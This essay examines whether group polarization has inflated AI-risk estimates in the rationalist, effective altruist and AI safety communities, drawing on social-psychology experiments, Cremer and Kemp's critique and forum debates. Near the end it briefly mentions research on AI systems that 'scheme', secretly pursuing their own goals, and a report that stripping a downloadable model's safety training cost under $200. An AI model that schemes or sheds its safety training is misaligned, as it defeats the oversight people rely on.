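# Group polarization as a criticism of AI safety, rationalist and effective altruist communities

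## What group polarization is and what the charge against AI risk communities says

Group polarization is the tendency of a group, after discussion, to hold a more extreme version of the view its members already leaned toward. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s. Critics argue that it has happened to the people most worried about advanced AI. They say these people talk mostly to each other, from shared assumptions and sources, and that years of this have pushed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe higher than the evidence supports. A 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp is the best-known academic statement of the worry about like-mindedness.

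These communities overlap heavily. The rationalist community, which is devoted to better reasoning, grew up around LessWrong, a web forum started in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its main discussion site is the EA Forum, and many of its members give priority to AI risk. Existential risk institutes, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, study threats of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety organisations, of which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley is among the oldest, do technical and policy research on keeping advanced systems under control. Many people post on both forums and move between the institutes and the organisations, and much of the money has come from one funder, Open Philanthropy,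 renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. But many AI safety researchers work in universities or companies and never post on either forum. Members of these communities often state a "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

### The experiments

Research on group polarization began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, which compared what people chose alone with what they chose together. The early studies used a questionnaire of imagined dilemmas. In one, an electrical engineer with a secure, modestly paid job is offered a job at a new company that would pay more and might give him a share in the ownership, but may fail. Respondents ticked the lowest chance of the company's success at which he should take the job: 1 in 10, 3 in 10, and so on up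 to 9 in 10, or never. People answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas in a group and answered again. On average, the groups accepted a lower chance of success than their members had accepted alone. Psychologists had expected a group to settle near its members' average, and they named the result the "risky shift". In follow-up work, the shift also appeared in people's individual answers after the discussion, and it was still there two to six weeks later.

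By 1968 Stoner had found that the direction of the shift depended on the dilemma. When people leaned toward caution on their own, groups became more cautious still. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni then named the wider phenomenon group polarization. The finding isn't specific to alarm, so a group of people who think AI catastrophe is unlikely should, by the same process, talk themselves into dismissing it.

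The experiment that critics of like-minded groups cite most often took place in Colorado in 2005. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007) put sixty-three citizens into small groups, some from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. After the groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Their anonymous answers shifted too, so they were not just conforming in public. But the sample was small, and there were no mixed groups for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the shift came from like-mindedness or from discussion itself.

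*The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023) reports a much larger British experiment that did compare like-minded groups with mixed ones. Most of its 724 Labour and Conservative supporters were randomly assigned to a same-party group or an evenly mixed one. Groups of six to eight talked on Zoom for half an hour about a government plan to tighten the asylum rules, while facilitators did little except keep the conversation going. On a scale of support from 0 to 10, Conservatives in same-party groups moved 0.54 points further toward the plan than Conservatives in mixed groups did, and Labour supporters in same-party groups moved 0.65 points further against it than those in mixed groups. This is good evidence that the people someone talks to can shift their opinions, but the effect was only about half a point, after one conversation on a partisan question.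 Nobody knows how it would add up over years on a forum.

### Why discussion shifts a group

There are two standard explanations, and both have decent support. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur proposed that people shift their views because of the arguments they hear. Suppose six people lean toward a view. Each knows one argument for it that the others haven't heard, and all six know the same argument against it. Once they share these arguments, each has heard five new ones in favour and none against. The group can therefore become more extreme without anyone flattering the others or reasoning badly. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) reports a computer simulation of this kind of exchange. The agents updated their beliefs by the rules of probability, yet positions still became more extreme in clusters of similar agents.

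Garold Stasser and William Titus found in the 1980s that groups spend much of their time discussing information every member already has, and often fail to bring out what only one member knows. So a discussion may contain more repetition and fewer new arguments than it seems to.

The other explanation is social comparison. People want the group to think well of them, so they look for what it values and take a position that matches everyone else's or goes slightly further in the same direction. A 1986 meta-analysis by Daniel Isenberg found substantial evidence for both processes. Arguments have more influence when the question has a correct answer that the group wants to find, while social comparison has more influence when the question is one of judgement and people answer in public. A p(doom) has features of both kinds of question, because there is a fact of the matter but nobody can look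 it up, and people post their numbers under names that others recognise.

In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens and found that juries systematically awarded more money than their median juror had favoured beforehand. They attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that higher awards are easier to argue for in the jury room than lower ones. Higher estimates of AI risk could conceivably have a similar advantage among people who regard complacency as the worse mistake, but the jury experiments cannot show whether they do.

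Outsiders also affect how a group polarizes. Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson found in 1990 that a group shifted toward risk when facing a cautious rival group and toward caution when facing a risk-taking one. Sunstein (2009) adds that when a group is cut off from outsiders, its members can discredit what outsiders know, and then "nothing will disturb the process of polarization". Sunstein's point connects the complaint that the AI risk communities are insular to the complaint that they are extreme.

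### When the effect weakens or reverses

Like-minded groups often polarize, but the rules of the conversation make a large difference. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, sorted people into like-minded groups by their attitude to a linguistic minority, then randomly gave some of the groups norms for deliberation. The groups that talked freely polarized, while equally like-minded groups with norms did not.

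Several other results come from Deliberative Polling, a method that gives participants balanced briefing papers, moderated small groups and, usually, a session with experts. Winograd and Siu (2022), in *Depolarizing Through Deliberation in Civics Education*, followed 38 groups of mostly liberal high school students through eighteen proposals on the economy and healthcare and found no systematic polarization. They credit the moderation, the added information and the fact that nobody asked the groups to reach a consensus. Khan and Siu (2023), in *How College Students Can Depolarize*, studied 541 students, most of them Democrats. Average opinion moved toward the middle on seven of twelve proposals, with statistically significant shifts on three, but moved away from the middle on some proposals about voting rules. Groups with no conservatives also hardened their views on certain questions. The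 study had no control group, so its before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the change the discussion caused.

The largest dataset bears less on the charge, although its results look even more reassuring. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue across twenty-one Deliberative Polls. Opinion moved toward the nearer extreme in 45.4% of them. But the organisers had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups were not designed to be like-minded, and Luskin and colleagues expect ordinary conversation among similar people to polarize. *Deliberation and Polarization* did compare like-minded with mixed groups, in an experiment where 216 people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organisation. Both kinds of group became more moderate, but the moderation disappeared once people decided alone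 again, and dividing money is a very different task from estimating a probability.

A forum like LessWrong has moderators and norms of argument, which make it more like the groups that did not polarize, but it does not give readers a balanced briefing before each thread. Earlier research also suggests that polarization is weaker in long-established groups and on problems the members know well, and many forum members have argued about AI risk for over a decade. However, one 2002 experiment found more polarization when participants were anonymous or could not see each other, although another study from the same year, in a more realistic online setting, found less than expected. None of these studies tested groups much like the AI risk communities, and they give no strong reason to presume either that these communities polarize or that they don't.

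### When a more extreme view is the right one

A group can end up more extreme than its members began without making a mistake. For example, five people might each start with a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, that some catastrophe is coming. Each then finds a piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. This doubles each person's odds to 2 to 19, so each alone reaches a probability of about 9.5%.

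Now they meet and share their evidence. If the five pieces are independent given the truth about the catastrophe, each one doubles the odds. The odds become 32 to 19, so everyone should move from 10% or less to about 63%. A psychologist who surveyed them would record strong polarization, even though the group had updated correctly on its evidence.

If all five have instead read the same essay, there is only one piece of evidence in the room. The right answer stays at 9.5%, and a group that reaches 63% has counted one argument five times. Between these cases, everything depends on how many separate pieces of evidence the five people really have:

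| Independent pieces of evidence | Correct odds | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63% |

People can sometimes pool evidence in this way from stated opinions alone. In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) discuss a rule that, for opinions about objective chances, in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. In the example, though, a listener would also need to know where each speaker started. Someone who says "9.5%" may have come up from 5% or down from 17%, and the listener should adjust in opposite directions in the two cases.

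There is even a modest reason to expect polarization to move groups toward the truth. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* notes that if a hypothesis is true, strong evidence for it is more likely to turn up than equally strong evidence against it. All else equal, the direction a group's evidence leans is therefore some indication of what is true.

Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) grant that rational updating can produce polarization, but think this explanation is implausible in many settings. They describe people as "Credulous Bayesians", who give too much weight to what others say when the speakers share a source, when the group is highly unrepresentative, or when people speak to win approval or to manipulate. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model in which agents who are naive about where their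 neighbours' information came from grow overconfident and drift toward extreme beliefs. It is easy to count one source twice in this way. For example, Fulay and Roy (2025) write in *The Empty Chair* that even homogeneous groups can depolarize with the right structure, but the study they cite for this is Khan and Siu's, so a reader who counted both papers as evidence would be counting one experiment twice.

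An unrepresentative group can reach a wrong estimate even when every member's evidence is independent. Suppose ten people look into the catastrophe. Five find evidence that doubles the odds and five find evidence that halves them. Someone who heard all ten would stay at 5%. But if only the worried five think the subject is worth discussing on a forum, they will pool their evidence, honestly and without double counting, and arrive at 63%.

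### What the charge has to show

Suppose the average p(doom) on a forum rises from 10% to 20% over a few years. Discussion among members may have raised their estimates. There may have been a selection effect, in which sceptics left and worried people joined but no individual changed their mind. Newcomers may have deferred to a researcher they admire, copying the figure without checking the reasons. Or people inside and outside the forum may all have seen the same new AI systems and drawn the same conclusion. The rise in the average is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

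Political researchers face the same difficulty. In a survey by Hobolt and colleagues, the gap in warmth British partisans felt toward the two parties was over 20 points wider among those who thought almost all their friends voted as they did than among those with mixed friends. Those friends may have widened the gap, but people with strong feelings may also choose friends who share them. The experiment therefore had to assign participants to groups at random.

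To support the charge, critics must show that members' views changed, that discussion inside the group caused the change (rather than recruitment or news), and that the change went further than the evidence warranted. Estimates from the same people at two dates would largely establish the first point. The second requires a comparison with similar people who followed the same news but did not take part in the discussion. The third is the hardest to show, because it requires a standard for what the evidence supports that does more than restate the judgement of the group or its critics, and on the question of extinction no outcome will arrive in time to settle who was right.

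## Cremer and Kemp's critique and the communities' replies

Carla Zoe Cremer first made the case against like-mindedness in a 2020 post on the EA Forum, drawing on five years around effective altruism. She wrote about "value-alignment", which members used to mean sharing the movement's outlook, not aligning AI systems. Cremer thought that EA organisations hired and funded people partly for their value-alignment. She could not find a public definition of the term. As far as she could tell, it meant agreeing with most of what EAs agree on, including values, methods and even diet.

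### How like-mindedness could stop a movement correcting itself

Cremer's argument starts from EA's aim of doing as much good as possible with each dollar and hour. Colleagues who already agree spend less time arguing about methods, so it makes sense to work with them. But people who agree on so much probably share blind spots too, and nobody in the group will find an overlooked alternative plausible enough to look into.

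Hierarchy then makes members more alike. A few central organisations give out grants, set research agendas and advise people where to donate, and staff move between them. Leaders who resemble each other fund and hire people who resemble them. Cremer wrote that members also revere these leaders for their intelligence, so someone puzzled by a leader's decision may keep quiet for fear of looking slow. Small disagreements are welcome because they show off critical thinking, but a challenge to the basics can mark a person as someone who "doesn't get it".

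Outsiders' objections also have no effect unless an influential insider takes them up, because members trust one another more than they trust academic experts. People who feel out of place leave or never join, which makes the group worse at noticing its own mistakes.

Most of this chain concerns who joins, who stays and who speaks up, but Cremer also made two claims about extreme beliefs. She wrote that extreme views can spread in EA because "intellectual superiority acts as a protective shield", meaning that members can attribute their disagreements with common sense to being smarter. She also complained that members adjust their estimates of extreme events to include extreme predictions "because they were predictions by other members". For example, a member who puts the chance of some catastrophe at 5% might hear that an admired researcher puts it at 50%. If she gives the researcher's estimate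 a fifth of the weight, her own rises to 14% without her having heard an argument.

That is deference, which isn't always a mistake. People who want to know about volcanoes are right to listen to volcanologists, and in 2020 few people outside these communities had thought for long about how AI could cause extinction. If members are the experts, it would be sensible for outsiders to give their forecasts extra weight too. But it is hard to tell whether they are experts. Anyone can check a volcanologist's past forecasts against eruptions, but forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. People may also take up AI risk research because they already believe the danger is high, which is rarely why people take up volcanology. Some AI risk researchers may also have taken their numbers from each other, so their agreement may be weak evidence.

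Cremer's evidence was mainly her own experience, plus surveys of EAs' moral views. In 2014 and 2015, 69% of the EAs surveyed favoured consequentialism, the theory that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. The figure was 64% in 2017 and 81% in 2019, compared with about 23% among academic philosophers. Cremer suggested that either consequentialism is correct and EAs are better than philosophers at seeing it, or something else, such as "pre-selection, selected readings or group think", produced the agreement. Selection probably accounts for a lot of it, since a movement for doing the most good will appeal to consequentialists. The rise from 64% to 81% looks like a shift toward an extreme, but different people may have answered each year. A person's moral theory is also very different from their estimate of AI risk.

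Cremer acknowledged that data on cognitive diversity in EA were sparse and asked for more. Her evidence of hero worship was also thin. One commenter shared her worry but thought some of her examples, such as fans' praise for the philosopher William MacAskill in a question-and-answer thread, were normal, nice things to say.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, turned from EA to the academic study of existential risk. Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so they were criticising their own field. They argue that one school of thought dominates it, which they call the techno-utopian approach (TUA). It combines three views:

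- transhumanism, which sees value in humans developing into beings with longer, richer lives and greater abilities;
- total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, including the well-being of extra people who could come to exist;
- strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

Few writers accept every part of the TUA, but Cremer and Kemp find much of it in the field's best-known books. They trace it to papers the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002 and 2003.

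These assumptions affect what counts as a risk. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity". A nuclear war that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this odd. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

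A defender can reply that people can want to prevent extinction without accepting the TUA. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of imminent extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, even without counting future generations. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, also appeals to obligations between generations and to the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp accept much of this. They write that there is a "strong case" for different moral theories to be concerned about extinction, and deny only that most of those theories support strong longtermism. The reply doesn't address their complaint about how researchers decide which risks are largest.

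### A narrow field and a speculative risk

Cremer and Kemp think the people making those decisions are too alike. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels, and a few very rich donors pay for much of it. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy alone had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that was for existential risk. Cremer and Kemp add that an unrepresentative view can still be correct, but they worry about relying on a single such view when so much is uncertain.

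Cremer and Kemp see AI as a case where the assessment of risk depends heavily on researchers' assumptions. They argue that researchers often rank AI above climate change, although there is far more data on climate change. One reason they give is that people can tell a seemingly more complete story about AI killing everyone, and nobody can yet rule it out. They think the ranking therefore partly reflects researchers' "personal preferences, biases, and imagination". Ord himself called the case for AI the most speculative for any major risk in his book.

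This could well happen, but Cremer and Kemp don't show that it did. For instance, they don't compare the rankings of researchers who start from different assumptions. One of their examples even counts against it. They say Ord's estimate for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, most of whom worked outside the existential risk field. They doubt the survey's value, but Ord was at least looking beyond his colleagues. The complaint about data is also weaker now, because researchers can experiment on far more capable AI systems than existed in 2021.

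Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord for recommending research on safe advanced AI when he could have recommended delaying or stopping its development, so their complaint is not simply that the field worries too much about AI. They suspect that the field treats new technology as unstoppable, or wants it too much to consider stopping. If so, like-mindedness made the field too timid about policy while also making AI seem more dangerous.

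Cremer and Kemp never mention group polarization. They argue that homogeneity leads to error, but they don't measure what members believed before and after they joined or talked to each other. They therefore give no evidence that anyone's views changed, which a charge of polarization requires. The history they describe fits a selection effect at least as well as polarization. If Bostrom's early papers already contained the TUA, the field may have attracted people who agreed with them.

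### Would a more diverse group get better answers?

Cremer and Kemp argue that cognitive diversity would make the field more accurate. They rely on a theorem and simulations that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. They also cite the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who built on that work to argue that inclusive democracies tend to make better decisions than a wise few.

In Hong and Page's simulation, 2,000 spots lie in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver looks for the highest value it can find, using a list of three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. It checks the spot 2 steps ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 7 and 11, and stops when none of the three helps. In a group, each solver starts where the last one got stuck. The best individual solvers tend to have similar step lengths, so they get stuck in the same places.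 A group picked at random has more varied step lengths, and on average it reaches a higher value than a group of the best solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial, because its assumptions nearly guarantee the result, and that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation. But Singer also worked with Patrick Grim and others on a version with less random values, where a method that does well on one problem is likely to do well on similar ones. In that version, groups of the best solvers could beat random groups because their expertise carried over between problems.

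A bigger obstacle to applying the theorem to p(doom) is that Hong and Page's solvers all agree which of two solutions is better as soon as they see them, so a newcomer's discovery can only help. If one researcher estimates 5% and another 50%, nobody can look up which is closer to the truth. The theorem is a better guide to searching for ideas. A disaster researcher might point out a way for societies to fail that philosophers had missed, and the philosophers could recognise it once they heard it.

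Landemore draws on another of Page's results, which is more useful for numerical estimates. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true chance of some event is 10%, and two like-minded forecasters say 14% and 16%. The table shows what happens when two newcomers join them.

| Estimates (%) | Group average (%) | Members' average squared error | Variance | Squared error of group average |
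|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 16 | 15 | 26 | 1 | 25 |
| 14, 16, 2, 4 | 9 | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| 14, 16, 40, 50 | 30 | 638 | 238 | 400 |

The newcomers who say 2% and 4% are less accurate on average than the original pair, but they greatly improve the group's answer because they err in the opposite direction. The newcomers who say 40% and 50% add even more diversity but make the answer much worse. So diversity helps if it offsets a group's errors, and nobody can yet check which way the AI risk communities err. There is still a case for recruiting outsiders, because adding people with the same bias can't cancel it out.

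### How the communities received the paper

In an accompanying forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer wrote that the published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them as likely sceptics. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were warranted, and that many other EAs had read the paper fairly and improved it. In a later essay for Vox, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she recalled that disagreeing with some of EA's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting".

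This testimony is first-hand, but it comes from people with a stake in the dispute and leaves the scholars anonymous. The fear matters even if it was unfounded, because researchers who expect to lose funding will keep their criticisms to themselves. The hostility may also have had other causes. A later commenter pointed out that Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism, had originally been a co-author, which might have made some reviewers suspicious of the motives behind the paper.

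MacAskill, one of EA's founders, replied that he was sorry people had discouraged publication. He offered to fund or otherwise support in-depth criticism of EA and longtermism, and asked readers to send him suggestions. In 2022 an EA contest offered $100,000 in prizes for such criticism.

Three grantmakers also answered in the thread. One promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp about funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes grants to EA projects, said it was interested in funding critiques of popular ideas. These public commitments count for something because the people who made them controlled money, but a grantmaker can sincerely welcome criticism and still find each critical proposal unconvincing. Commenters argued about this at length. Most agreed that funders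 shouldn't have to pay for bad work, but several doubted that anyone can reliably tell bad work from work whose conclusions they dislike.

A commenter called Rubi made the most detailed objection to the paper itself, saying that the paper covered too much and skipped over the defences of the views it attacked. Rubi's main example was differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp write that it is "unclear why" this would work better than bans. Rubi asked how over 20 reviewers could have failed to supply a reason, and also wanted the paper to discuss how a democracy could represent future generations.

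Cremer answered that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad, that readers should treat the paper like a research agenda, and that the policy lacked peer-reviewed support. Rubi replied that Cremer and Kemp needed to address only the most obvious counterarguments. That seems fair about differential development, but the paper does address some defences. For example, Cremer and Kemp describe the argument that military and economic competition forces states to build powerful technologies, and answer it by citing the 1976 treaty against weather warfare, which seems to have curtailed research in that area.

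### From criticism to pluralism

The argument spread after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and EA lost one of its largest sources of money. Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, noted that MacAskill now said he had been wrong to give reforms a low priority, and found it annoying that he said so only after the collapse.

In January 2023 an anonymous group calling itself ConcernedEAs published a long post on the forum. It argued from research on collective intelligence that a community trying to find the truth should be diverse, egalitarian and open to outside information, and that EA was too homogeneous, hierarchical and insular. A follow-up the next month distinguished shallow criticism, which it said EA welcomes, from deep criticism of EA's orthodoxies and power structures. The group said that deep critics had to watch their tone and pretend to be deferential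 to get a hearing.

These posts add some testimony, but less than they might appear to. ConcernedEAs relied partly on the treatment of Cremer and Kemp, which was already public. When someone asked for more examples of suppressed work, the group replied that there would naturally be few, because the critics had never published. That may be true, but it makes the claim of suppression very hard to test. The first post got a warm reception, with a score of 261 on the forum, but its proposals for sharing power met more resistance. One commenter pointed out that letting EAs vote on Open Philanthropy's spending would put them in charge of about $10 billion, and that somebody would first have to decide who counted as an EA.

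In August 2023 eighteen researchers signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which came out of a workshop that Cremer's and Kemp's institutes had held that May. Gideon Futerman of Oxford was its principal author, and the signatories included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. They agreed that the field was not pluralistic enough and called for more disciplines, more countries and less dependence on a few funders. They also admitted that a more varied field would have more conflict and would be slower to agree on priorities.

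Forum readers were sceptical. One called the statement a crowd-pleaser and wanted a list of the views that deserved more attention. Another said that if "differences are a strength", the field should want more Trump supporters and homophobes, and that calls for diversity usually turned out to be calls for more left-wing politics. Futerman replied that the statement was mainly about methods and assumptions, and that the community would have to negotiate its limits, since he didn't want racists in it, for example. The objection exposes a gap in the case for diversity. Hong and Page's result is about different ways of solving a problem, so it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from every kind of difference.

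Futerman gave an example of what the field might have missed. He guessed that if the field had actively discussed both geoengineering and AI, its members would have explored pausing or stopping the development of advanced AI much earlier. The guess can't be tested, but it fits Cremer and Kemp's 2021 complaint that the field rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies.

Some institutions have since supported the critique's aims. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) published a statement in favour of a pluralistic field. In March 2024 CSER (2024), the Cambridge centre where Kemp had worked on the paper, announced that its researchers and collaborators had signed a statement of their community's goals and values. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024), first released as a preprint, came out the same year as a chapter in an academic book, with its argument largely unchanged.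 The critique had become a respectable position within the field, but neither the statements nor the chapter measured whether the field's range of opinion had widened.

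## How arguments and framings spread in the communities

A community can overestimate AI risk even if all its members argue fairly, because they can only weigh the arguments that reach them. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had taken part in a rationality camp run by people from the rationalist community, made this criticism in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He put the chance of doom from AI by 2070 at around 10%, but he thought something was going wrong when people treated catastrophe as nearly certain.

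### A lopsided supply of arguments

Sempere wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had worked as hard on counterarguments. People who think the case for AI risk is nonsense will probably do something else rather than spend years rebutting it, so the best sceptical arguments may never get written. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian theology, where far more people work full-time on defending the faith than on attacking it, so the defenders' case often looks stronger even to a fair-minded reader. The forecaster added that a view defended this way can still be right, since defenders of evolution also built up large collections of answers to creationists.

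Sempere had also heard people in the field say that every sceptic has a different objection, so they have to convince sceptics one at a time. If ten newcomers each bring a different objection and members have a prepared answer to each, all ten lose their arguments and nobody has to consider the objections together. Yet ten half-answered objections might add up to a good reason for doubt. This resembles Burnstein and Vinokur's explanation of group polarization, in which people shift because they hear more new arguments on one side. But reading mostly one side's arguments could have the same effect on someone who never joins a discussion.

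The effect of searching harder for arguments on one side depends on how many good arguments people have yet to find. Suppose a reader knows six good arguments for high risk and two against. If three times as much work went into finding the first kind, she should expect about that ratio even if both kinds are equally common. One commenter replied that the field is old enough for this to matter much less. If people have found all ten good arguments on one side and nine out of ten on the other, the reader is missing very little. The reply is more convincing for abstract arguments, which people have debated for decades, than for evidence from new AI systems, where researchers are still choosing which experiments to run.

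Another commenter, who worked at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that people with estimates near 5% had already allowed for these problems. This commenter found the arguments of worried experts persuasive, but lowered the resulting number out of distrust for those experts' social environment, and called this deferring "at a discount". This is sensible but doesn't stop drift, because someone who always halves the experts' figure will still go from 5% to 10% when the experts go from 10% to 20%. The commenter also noticed that discounting gives the experts a reason to exaggerate. A third reader asked why people settled on 5% rather than one in a thousand, and suspected that "5%" often just meant "can't rule it out".

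Framing can affect an estimate as much as evidence does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated AI risk by splitting it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Six steps at 80% each give a total probability of about 26%, while six at 60% give about 5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that this method is biased toward low answers. Sempere wanted to give both views some weight, but felt social pressure to treat Carlsmith's method as debunked. A commenter who liked Soares's arguments agreed that "debunked" was too strong.

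Sempere wrote that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of AI risk, and he suspected that local leaders treat high estimates as the rational ones. From his time at the camp, he thought that taking people away from their normal lives makes them more open to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. A commenter more kindly suggested that the idea of AI killing everyone sounds so much like science fiction that people need friends to take it seriously with. People may also move there because they are already getting more worried. Sempere didn't count how many people changed their estimates, and he said he was partly reacting to a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held.

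### Careers, forums, forecasts and prizes

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues from Princeton published an ethnography of the AI safety community, describing its ideas and habits in detail. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the work began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was putting large sums into the field. The team looked at who received the fund's money and at the websites where community members find jobs and share research.

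Ahmed and her colleagues argue that four activities hold the community together and spread its ideas. The first is building a community online, through career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours, for example, steers people toward problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and lists jobs working on them. On the forums, people build on each other's posts quickly and without peer review. LessWrong's moderators check newcomers' first contributions, and members' votes count for more as their own posts earn votes, so established members have more influence over what others see. The other three activities are forecasting, which gives members numbers to discuss; research papers, which turn their worries into technical projects; and prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the community cares about.

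Many members have also read the same books. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed named Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* as part of the community's canon. Some of the members' agreement may therefore come from these few books. Outsiders may also not realise that several of the people they hear from belong to the same community. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down their links to EA.

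However, every academic field has career advice, standard textbooks and prizes, and these can spread doubts as well as worries. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest about AI risk, and most of the winning essays argued for less risk or slower progress than many members expected. People can also join a community without accepting its beliefs. Ahmed, an open critic of the field who has spoken of its "manufactured urgency", said most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, but not all were effective altruists or longtermists. She had also met people in EA clothing who said they just liked the community. The ethnography explains how a belief could spread, but it doesn't track anyone's beliefs over time.

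Ahmed has since described the ideas reaching a much wider audience. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that philanthropists fund journalism fellowships in major newsrooms and that people from AI safety made up about a fifth of *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI. This spread makes it harder to test the community's views against independent ones. Sempere, for example, wanted to know what views people in the AI industry had formed by working with the technology, but realised that the safety community might already have influenced them.

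### Separation from academic research

Much of the AI safety field works outside universities, which could be another source of criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that AI safety researchers have built a parallel system for training, funding and publishing, and that their ideas get too little scrutiny as a result. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the field's largest donor. The article reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Researchers and funders in the Bay Area often share offices and friends, and some live together or date each other.

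David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. A common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer also quotes researchers who worry that such insularity could lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They studied claims that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue their own goals, and compared these claims to the work of researchers fifty years ago who read too much into apes' use of language. They noted that a small, tight-knit group had written most of the papers on scheming, and they warned of "groupthink". They still took the danger of scheming seriously and wanted better experiments.

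The article also includes several responses to its criticism. Academics dismissed AI safety as a fringe interest for years, so the researchers had little choice but to organise themselves. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow when the technology changes so quickly. Machine learning researchers in general now share most of their work before peer review, and some reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviewing. These are good reasons not to wait for journals, but it is still unclear who will check the work instead.

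*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny, one person did all the coding, and the study did not compare these papers with other AI papers, so safety research may be no worse than other AI research.

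*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used far more data. It used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics, a field that studies present harms such as bias. Of the collaborations it counted, 83.1% were within one field. But ethics researchers collaborated within their own field almost as much as safety researchers did, and about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The study also left out forum posts, where many members of the AI risk communities do much of their arguing.

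### LessWrong before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence about the forums themselves comes from a study of 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment. The posts date from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers read a sample and found two framings. In "abstract" posts, writers use theory to argue about future AI. One writer argues that almost any plan capable of achieving a superhuman technological goal would kill everyone if carried out. "Tangible" posts are about the harm people could do with current systems. One reports that removing the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a language model that people could download and modify, cost less than $200.

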